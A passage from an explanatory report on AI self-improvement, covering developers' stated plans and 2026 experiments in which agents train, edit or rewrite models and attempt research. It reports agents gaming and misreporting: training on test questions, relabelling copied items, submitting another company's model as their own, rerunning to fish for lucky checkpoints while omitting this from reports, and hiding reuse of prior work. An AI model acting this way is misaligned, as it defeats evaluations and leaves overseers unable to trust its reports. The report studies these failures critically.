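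Favaro and Clark consider three possible futures. In one, progress stalls. More computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case the field would need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. Chip factories and power grids might also fail to keep up, or an outside shock could cut the supply of computing power. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same kind of curve. It expects large changes even with today's models, as companies of 100 people increasingly do the work of 1,000.

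Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one of compounding gains, in which AI does most of the development work while people set the research directions and judge the results. Favaro and Clark argue that this could happen even if Claude never acquires good research taste. People would spend most of their time choosing directions, which is a small part of the work, so each person could steer far more projects. They also suggest that taste may be an ordinary ability that models lack for a while and then learn, as happened with explaining jokes.

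Favaro and Clark write that a 100-person company could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. They give no calculation for these multiples, but the essay puts direction-setting at a "single-digit" percentage of the work. If it takes 5% and Claude does everything else instantly, a person who only sets directions could handle 20 projects in the time that one used to take. At 1%, the limit would be 100 projects, just enough for a hundredfold gain, the lower of Anthropic's two figures. A thousandfold gain would require the human share to fall to 0.1%, so AI would have to take over most of the direction-setting as well, which is hard to reconcile with people still steering the research.

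In the remaining scenario, AI systems reach full self-improvement. The speed of AI development then depends on how much computing power is available and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. People mostly oversee and check what Favaro and Clark call an expanding "virtual lab". Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in this scenario. The models might solve the problem or be wise enough to stop. But the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could grow with each generation until people lose control.

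Even then, Favaro and Clark do not expect the rest of the world to change as fast as the laboratory. More intelligence cannot remove the wait to see what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen sooner. They discuss how AI could change AI development, but leave open how this would affect most people's daily lives.

*When AI builds itself* is therefore a forecast that also states Anthropic's preference for the world to have the option of slowing down. Axios reports that Anthropic also planned to discuss self-improvement with lawmakers. In the autumn, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. The statement comes from its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public in the United States, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who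 works at OpenAI. Such a filing has to warn investors about important developments, so the statement carries more legal weight than an essay, but it doesn't commit the company to automating any particular part of its research.

### Google's "RSI treadmill"

Most of the evidence for Google's position comes from interviews with its executives. In October 2026, the company released a video discussion of its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. In the video, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill" and that researchers and the model now worked together on the next version, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Business Insider reports that Brin had pushed for more resources for recursive self-improvement.

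According to the Russian report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* ("Google claims self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration", 2026), Brin cited the Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, as evidence that the process was working, and said that the company would be a couple of models further on by the time the video appeared. Vihan Jain, Google DeepMind's head of RSI and AI for science, wrote on X that the process had accelerated when a post-training team began asking for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips.

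Research teams usually compete for processors to run their own experiments. If a team would rather have the same computing power as time with a model, as in Jain's remark, it must expect the model's work to be worth more than the experiments it gives up. One team's request is only an anecdote, but a company could count such requests, and the count would be better evidence of what researchers value than an executive's description.

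Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more restrained than Brin. In an interview summarised in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he said that Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". He described loops in which agents help researchers with parts of a model's development, and he expected this collaboration to continue into 2027. He and Brin can both be right, because Brin was talking about the beginning of the process and Pichai about its end. Researchers interviewed for a Gladstone AI report that month, including some from Google DeepMind, mostly expected RSI to arrive within three to 12 months. Whether they disagree with Pichai depends on how much human involvement each of them would still allow.

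On Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call, Pichai described how Google's own teams used Argon, then told investors to expect further acceleration over the next 12 months, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. A columnist's account, Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, makes the stronger claim that the company "said to expect rapid improvement" because of RSI. This is a paraphrase, so it is weak evidence that Pichai promised such improvement.

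Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, made the most direct claim. He told the Financial Times in late November that he attributed the recent leap in Gemini's abilities partly to models that help develop later models. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he also promised to keep people overseeing the process because of the danger of losing control. Google DeepMind had discussed the same technology in its podcast on 19 November. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the interview by unwire.hk, notes that Kavukcuoglu disclosed neither the size of the improvement nor the full training process. His explanation goes further than Google DeepMind's October safety report on Argon, which attributed that model's unusually good results to more investment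 and computing power.

Google can afford to pursue this. Mathur reports that Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure. Pichai said the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to leave enough processors for frontier AI development. He did not say how much of that computing went to automated research. He also thought some scarcity was good for researchers because it pushed them to find more efficient methods.

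### Meta and xAI

In April 2025, before OpenAI announced its dates, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent to advance its Llama models. This aim closely resembles OpenAI's, but Zuckerberg gave no date or definition of success in the interview. In a public letter that July, he wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly.

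In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI announced Macrohard, a project meant to reproduce the work of a software company with AI agents. Such agents might be useful in AI research, but Musk presented the project as a rival to Microsoft. When xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba left in February 2026, he predicted that self-improvement loops would probably start running within a year. He was speaking for himself, so his prediction is poor evidence of the company's plans.

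### Alibaba and MiniMax

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a public roadmap to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has three stages, in which models first learn to reason, then to act with tools, and finally to improve themselves. In the last stage, he expected AI to build its own training infrastructure, improve its flow of data and upgrade its own architecture. Those tasks make up much of the work of designing a language model, but Wu gave no date for that stage.

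In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam sorts self-improvement into five types, from productivity gains for researchers to a runaway loop. He sees real progress on the first two, which include strong models that train smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence yet for the third, although he notes that Alibaba had "just made some strong claims". He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but not a runaway loop without a conceptual breakthrough.

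When MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released M2.7 in March 2026, it described the model as its first to take a deep part in its own development. For more than 100 rounds, an internal version looked at where an agent had failed, planned and made a change to the agent's harness, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax said it expected such work to move gradually towards full autonomy and eventually to cover training data, model training and evaluation. M2.7 changed only the harness in those rounds, so the example resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine more than a model that redesigns its own network.

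### Startups with results and startups with funding

Sakana AI has the longest public record among the startups. David Ha and Llion Jones, both formerly at Google, founded it in Tokyo in 2023 with Ren Ito. Jones co-invented the Transformer. The company raised about $135 million in November 2025, at a valuation of roughly $2.65 billion. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that it has since launched an RSI Lab. By then Sakana AI had published the AI Scientist and worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, so outsiders could examine its methods, and they found serious faults in those of the AI Scientist.

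Weco AI is much smaller and has a narrower product. It developed AIDE, the harness used in the MLE-bench tests. AIDE can also help companies that have a measurable problem but no interest in self-improving AI.

Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, was founded mainly to pursue self-improving AI. Press reports in the spring of 2026 put its first large funding round at $500 million or more and its valuation at around $4 billion. The company was only months old, so investors were paying mainly for the idea and the founders' earlier research.

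Ricursive Intelligence has a similar name but works on chips. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led the AlphaChip project at Google, which used reinforcement learning to arrange the components of a processor. They want AI to speed up chip design, so that better chips can train better AI, which can then design the next chips. The company raised $35 million in December 2025 and $300 million more in January 2026, at a valuation of $4 billion. The evidence for the approach at that point came from the founders' work at Google. This loop would be slower than one made only of software, because each new chip has to be manufactured.

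Reflection AI only partly belongs in this group. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly at Google DeepMind, founded it in 2024 on the idea that autonomous coding could lead to superintelligence. The company released Asimov, an agent that answers engineers' questions about their company's code. Such an agent would help an AI laboratory, as it would any other software company. In October 2025 Reflection AI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, but by then its main stated aim was to build powerful open-weight models.

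### Stated aims and published support

| Developer | Stated aim | Date of statement | Published in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028 | October 2025 | Two reports on its own research; MLE-bench and PaperBench |
| Anthropic | No target; expects AI to do most development while people set directions | June 2026 | An essay with internal data |
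| Google | No target date; models that help to build the next Gemini, under human oversight | October and November 2026 | AlphaEvolve; a safety report on Argon |
| Meta | An AI research agent to advance its Llama models | April 2025 | The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark |
| Alibaba | Self-improvement as the last stage of its roadmap | September 2025 | Claims that Naam calls strong |
| MiniMax | A gradual move to full autonomy in model development | March 2026 | An account of M2.7's work on its own harness |
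| Sakana AI | Self-improving AI, through its RSI Lab | 2026 | The AI Scientist; the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Self-improving AI as the company's purpose | 2026 | The founders' earlier research |
| Ricursive Intelligence | AI that designs the chips for later AI | December 2025 | The founders' work on AlphaChip at Google |
| Reflection AI | Open models; earlier, superintelligence through autonomous coding | October 2025 | The Asimov coding agent |

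## Agents that train and improve small models, 2026

In 2026, researchers published several experiments in which a language model improved a small model, or itself, on a fixed metric. The experiments are modest compared with the developers' plans, but outsiders can see exactly what the model changed and how the researchers measured the gain.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The project has three main files. The agent edits only the training script, which contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop. A second file, which the agent may not change, prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the third file, a page of plain-English instructions.

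The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. A byte is about one letter of English, and a lower score is better. Data Science Dojo, a training company, describes one cycle:

1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training script, about 630 lines.
2. It decides on a change and edits the script.
3. The script trains a model for five minutes.
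4. The agent reads the score and the peak memory use from a log file.
5. If the score has improved, the agent saves the change. Otherwise it restores the old script.

In an invented example, the current script scores 0.9950. The agent lets the learning rate decline over the last 40% of the run instead of the last 20%, and the score falls to 0.9938. It keeps the change and now has to beat 0.9938. Next it adds layers to the network. Each update now takes longer, so the model trains on less text in five minutes and scores 0.9961. The agent removes the layers, although the deeper network might have scored better in a five-hour run. Giving every experiment the same short run makes the results comparable, but it favours changes that help early in training.

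Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let the agent work for two days, during which it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster, so each change saved roughly 0.6% of the training time on average.

The result on the larger model matters most because it shows that the changes helped outside the five-minute test. But the larger model was still fairly small, and some of Primer's gains shrank in bigger models. As with architecture search, a comparison with random changes to the same settings would be useful. Anthropic has a similar standing test of Claude on code for training small models.

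### How luck can look like progress

Two runs of the same training script give slightly different scores, because the initial weights and often the order of the text are random. A loop that keeps the best score so far will therefore sometimes keep a run that scored better only by chance. In the invented example below, none of the changes has any effect. The true score is always 1.0000, and the measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.0010.

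| Script | Measured score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0003 | Starting point |
| Change A | 1.0009 | Reverted |
| Change B | 0.9994 | Kept |
| Change C | 1.0001 | Reverted |
| Change D | 0.9996 | Reverted |
| Change E | 0.9985 | Kept |

The log shows two discoveries and a gain of 0.0018. If somebody ran the final script again many times, it would average 1.0000.

The number of such false discoveries is easy to calculate. If all the changes are useless, the agent keeps change number *k* only when its run happens to be the best of the *k* + 1 runs so far, and the chance of that is 1/(*k* + 1). Over *n* useless changes, the expected number kept is

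1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* + 1).

For 700 changes this comes to about 6, whatever the size of the random variation. Karpathy's agent kept 20, and many of its other changes probably made the model worse, which reduces the number likely to have been kept by luck. The 11% gain on the larger model also shows that the 20 changes worked as a set, though not that each of them helped.

A lucky record can also block real progress. If the next change in the example improves the true score by 0.0010, to 0.9990, its measured score still has to beat the recorded 0.9985. That will happen only about 31% of the time, so the agent will probably discard its first real improvement.

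The remedy is to run the old and new scripts several times and compare the averages. Four runs of each instead of one would halve the error of the comparison but need four times as much computing.

Reruns can also make the problem worse. When Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method, Owen and Bye found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reran nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model's weights). Averaging the runs would have made the result more reliable.

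### PostTrainBench

An agent in autoresearch starts with a working training script. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger job, with no training code or data to start from. Each agent had ten hours on a single H100 processor to post-train a pretrained model for one target benchmark. It had internet access and could use any post-training method. The study paired four pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights, including SmolLM3, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 tasks.

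The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, averaged 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, which their developers had post-trained, averaged 51.1%.

| Benchmark | Untrained, % | Trained by Opus 4.6, % | Official version, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
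| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training adds fewer points. GPQA, for example, counts three times as much as BFCL.

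Much of the agents' improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untrained models averaged 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, and ten hours of training added only about five points to that. On GPQA, the models that Opus 4.6 trained scored about the same as random guessing, which would score 25%. Rank and colleagues expected scores of around 30% to be fairly easy to reach this way, and thought that much higher scores would require reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or new methods.

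The agents mostly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They focused on choosing the examples and adjusting the settings. Only agents built on Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. Many agents stopped hours before the deadline.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 collected about 203,000 programming examples to train a small model, but the training timed out after nearly six hours. With four hours left, it cut the set to 20,000 examples and finished a smaller training run. It then fixed a missing configuration file, trained again and raised the small model's score on HumanEval from 0% to 37.3%.

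Agents sometimes outperformed the developers' official models on a single benchmark. On BFCL, which tests function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and another run brought SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. The official models also have to converse, write and reason in several languages, whereas the agent could optimize for function calling alone. The results are therefore a fair test of narrow optimization, but they are a poor guide to whether an agent could train a general-purpose assistant.

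Newer agents probably do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, which GPT-5.6 Sol trained to an average score of 36.5%. The untrained model scored 4.5% and the official version 44.8%, so the agent closed about 79% of the gap. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% in March, but that figure is an average over all four models, so the two aren't directly comparable. Results still varied by task. GPT-5.6 Sol's model outscored the official one on BFCL, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, compared with the official model's 49.2%.

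Other groups have built harnesses for this work, such as DataMaster, which organises the agent's search for training data as a tree of attempts. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates many post-training tasks, so that a model can learn to do post-training by training on them.

### Cheating on PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues did not allow agents to train on the test questions or submit a different model. They had a language model review each run, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. When they extended the evaluation to more agents, the reviewer raised 23 flags across five of them.

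The most common way to cheat was to download the test and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Other agents copied test questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 once added "_custom" to the names of copied HumanEval functions and left the problems unchanged. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own and wrote in a script comment that it had done so.

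Some violations may have been mistakes. The BFCL test questions are stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without noticing they were the test. The same agent achieved the record 89% for Gemma on BFCL, so that result is reliable only if the reviewer caught the contaminated runs. In another run, the agent noted that it was not allowed to create training data with OpenAI's API, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in its context by then.

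Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags, so the link between ability and cheating is weak in these results. Because agents sometimes cheat, somebody has to inspect how they obtained their scores, which adds work to every experiment.

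### Language models that edit weights

Agents on PostTrainBench change a model's weights by training it. SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in June 2025, is a simpler form of self-training. A model writes its own training examples and then trains on them. *Harness-S* (2026) groups SEAL with the self-rewarding models of 2024 because both update a model's weights using material the model produced. The model determines its training data, but an ordinary optimizer still calculates the new weights.

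In November 2026, two groups had a language model change weights directly instead of using an optimizer. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used GPT-6 Astra. It found that a small reasoning model often got stuck repeating itself, traced the fault to one direction in the model's internal states, and removed that direction from two layers. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, reports that Astra edited 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, so the large gain in the first model probably came from repairing one serious fault.

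In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems and a workspace where it could read and overwrite its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. The software blocked all training, so the model had to work out each change and write the code for it.

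In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers had reached the length limit, while 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It compared its internal states during 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and took the average difference between them as a direction, *u*. It then edited two matrices in the eighth layer by

*W* ← *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*.

The product *uu*ᵀ*W* is the part of the matrix's output that points along *u*, so the edit removes 5% of that part. The model's accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

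Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved practice problems before each submission. In eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times. The submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points over the original model. The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer. This setting influences how quickly a layer's summary of earlier text fades. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of space. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times without giving an answer. The edit probably helped more by letting the model finish its answers than by teaching it mathematics.

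The 6.6-point gain is very unlikely to be luck, because each model answered every problem eight times and the difference was highly significant even after accounting for the choice among eight sessions. The claim that smaller models cannot do this is less secure, because each size had only one or two sessions. In the same family, the 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models broke themselves by adding random noise.

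In another experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left it able to solve almost nothing. They then had the undamaged model repair the copy without telling it where the fault was. The model found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix, and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. This raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the model's other changes lowered accuracy overall. The model diagnosed the fault using only the weights and tests, though the fault was unusually conspicuous.

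Neither group's experiment shows compounding. In the MIT experiment, the edited model was much weaker than Astra and did not help to improve it. In the other experiment, every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the last, but three unrelated results would come in rising order by chance one time in six. Showing compounding would require the edited model to run the next session and find better edits than the original could.

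### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco AI has tried this kind of test on a harness. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it leaves the models' weights alone. The agent being rewritten works on tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm, with a fixed budget in dollars. Its grade is its average score on data that it never sees:

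*g* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *r*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the hidden score on task *t* and *T* is the number of tasks. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it gets a higher grade.

Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco AI's own product, which people had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. By the arithmetic used above for autoresearch, 99 rewrites that changed nothing would have produced about four acceptances, so the number of accepted rewrites is not by itself evidence of progress.

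Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, including MLE-bench and a weather-forecasting task. The final agent matched or beat the human-made product on all four. An agent from halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of them, so the later rewrites did not improve performance on every task.

The original agent put its full history into most prompts. The accepted changes replaced this with a short summary, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments. The final agent also switched between five search strategies instead of always building on its highest-scoring solution. Another rewrite added a penalty for suspiciously high scores, meant to guard against luck, but Srikanth and colleagues found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

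Reward hacking also fell, although the grade did not measure it. In 21 of 38 tests with graphics programs (55%), the original agent produced speed-ups that did not carry over to real training. The final agent did so in 12 (32%). The drop is encouraging, but the number of tests is too small for a precise estimate.

Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test" to find out whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. They had the agent from halfway through the run propose 50 further rewrites, and had Weco AI's human-made agent do the same from the same starting point, three times each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-made one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rewrites, compared with about 40 for the human-made one, but the runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive. More runs would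 have cost too much.

### The cost of checking

Every safeguard so far, from repeated runs to hidden tests, takes computing power. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much computing power an agent uses to improve itself, in addition to what it uses for its tasks. They compared several published methods with an agent that never learned anything and with a simple method of their own. After every four tasks, the agent using their method reviewed its failures and revised a page of notes, which it included in later prompts. It never tested whether the new notes were better.

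The table shows results for 89 command-line tasks with one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the agent's harness, EvoSkill writes reusable instructions, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from past tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for the tasks, millions | Tokens for improvement, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 | 0 |
| ReasoningBank | 69.7% | 190 | 9 |
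| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 | 716 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 | 418 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 | 578 |
| Simple notes | 78.7% | 214 | 0.3 |

The simple notes did at least as well as the other three methods in all four of the paper's settings, and used on average 66 to 71% fewer total tokens. Their lead over Meta-Harness here is a single task, so it is safer to call the two equal. Verification made up between 75% and 94% of the tokens the other three methods used for improvement, mainly because they repeatedly ran the agent on old tasks to compare versions.

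The comparison partly reflects how short the series of tasks was. Excluding its search, Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens on the 89 tasks than the notes method. If it stopped searching and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would take about 1,700 tasks to make up for the 578 million tokens the search used. That might be worthwhile for a company that runs an agent millions of times, but somebody with a few hundred tasks would do better with notes.

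ELITE, the coding agent that rewrote its own harness, avoids most of this cost by not scoring new versions on tasks. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent first makes several copies of itself, each with a different improvement. It then reads their code and combines the compatible changes into a new version. Automatic checks confirm only that the program is sound and runs. A lucky score cannot mislead such a system, but nothing in the process would catch a change that runs correctly and makes the agent worse.

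## Tests of whole research projects, 2026

In the experiments on small models, agents tried to raise a score. Research also requires coming up with an idea and showing that it works. Between July and October 2026, three groups tested agents on larger pieces of research. The agents did poorly on two of the tests and well on the third, whose goal was the easiest to measure.

### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

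Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one that people recently invented. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in January.

SDPO addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning for language models. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at a problem and each attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, often just 1 or 0. Every token in the attempt then gets the same credit:

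*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*).

If two of eight programs pass their tests, the mean score is 0.25. Training makes every token of the two successful programs more likely (credit 0.75) and every token of the six failures less likely (credit −0.25), even those in correct lines. If all eight fail, every credit is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

A failed program usually leaves more information than a zero, such as an error message. SDPO uses that information in four steps:

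1. The model answers a question *x* with an attempt *y*.
2. The environment returns feedback *f*, for example an error message with a line number. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, *f* can include that solution.
3. The same model reads the question together with the feedback, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original attempt. It writes nothing new.
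4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the revised ones.

The credit for a token *a* at position *t* is therefore

*A*ₜ(*a*) = log[π(*a* | *x*, *f*, *y* before *t*) / π(*a* | *x*, *y* before *t*)],

where π is the model's probability. If a token had a probability of 0.8 without the feedback and 0.1 with it, its credit is about −2.1, and training makes it much less likely. A token with the same probability both times gets no credit or blame. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The revised probabilities dropped at only a few tokens, where the mistake was.

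On a set of competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% with SDPO, against 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. With SDPO, the model matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. SDPO adds little computing, because calculating probabilities for existing text is much faster than writing new text. After five hours of training on biology questions, however, the same model scored 56.8% with SDPO and 59.9% with GRPO.

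### InnovationEval

Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with the ideas, program them, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Owen and Bye compared the size of the improvements, so the models did not have to rediscover SDPO itself.

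Only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the baseline; Fable 5's technique didn't help. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training significantly slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. SDPO gained 7.6 points in competitive programming, and 15% of that would be about one point. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

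Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns it used to get lucky scores only in passing, and only for some measurements. Sol's report left them out, although both models had noted while working that reruns would inflate their results. The reports also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Such reports can mislead without making a directly false statement, so reading them is not enough to check the work.

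Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" and got the highest score of all with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but did not say that it had based its method on existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of these three models matched the published result.

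Owen and Bye conclude that agents are limited both in coming up with ideas and in carrying them out. This also makes the 15% harder to interpret. If an agent given the paper scores below 100%, some of the shortfall in the main test reflects weak execution rather than a lack of invention. That agent's score would be a better ceiling for measuring inventiveness alone.

InnovationEval's larger limitation is that it is based on one technique, SDPO, a human success chosen after the fact. Many human attempts to improve on a strong training method also fail. Giving several researchers the same instructions and the same 3,000 hours would show how hard the problem is. Agents might also do better at inventing a data filter or a faster kernel than at inventing a loss function. The test also becomes outdated quickly, because a model trained after the paper appeared may reproduce the answer from its training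 data. Owen and Bye plan to extend the method and repeat it. For now, the 15% applies to one problem and does not measure the share of AI research that agents can do.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research in which a good result need not be a higher score. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has changed in character. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation,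 because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their findings.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for processors, and full internet access. They did all the engineering, including reviewing literature, running hundreds of experiments and fixing machines that crashed. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. People stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for more readable papers.

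The original authors gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their main objections were about judgement:

- The agent studying personas had picked its five main traits by hand, trained on a small dataset without justifying its size, and used a measure that might have been circular.
- The agent studying tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".
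- Both papers were so dense that the graders struggled to find what mattered. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

The graders found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when those weak tests failed, so they were left with their least interesting ideas. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) reports similar impatience and poor resource management in agents built on older models.

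The agents could also get reviews from other AI systems while they worked. In about fifteen rounds, their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but did not rethink the data or the method.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, which the agents in InnovationEval had done. The agents often dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But they still overclaimed by treating a few weak negative results as a substantial finding, which a check for faked scores would not catch.

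Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the question their own way and knew that AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or harness probably doesn't fully explain them. The alternative, blind review, is not very reliable either, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Blind review also doesn't reveal how many generated papers a developer discarded first, which was a limitation of the AI Scientist's workshop test too. Shadow evaluation avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. The team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from the same project.

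### Automated alignment researchers

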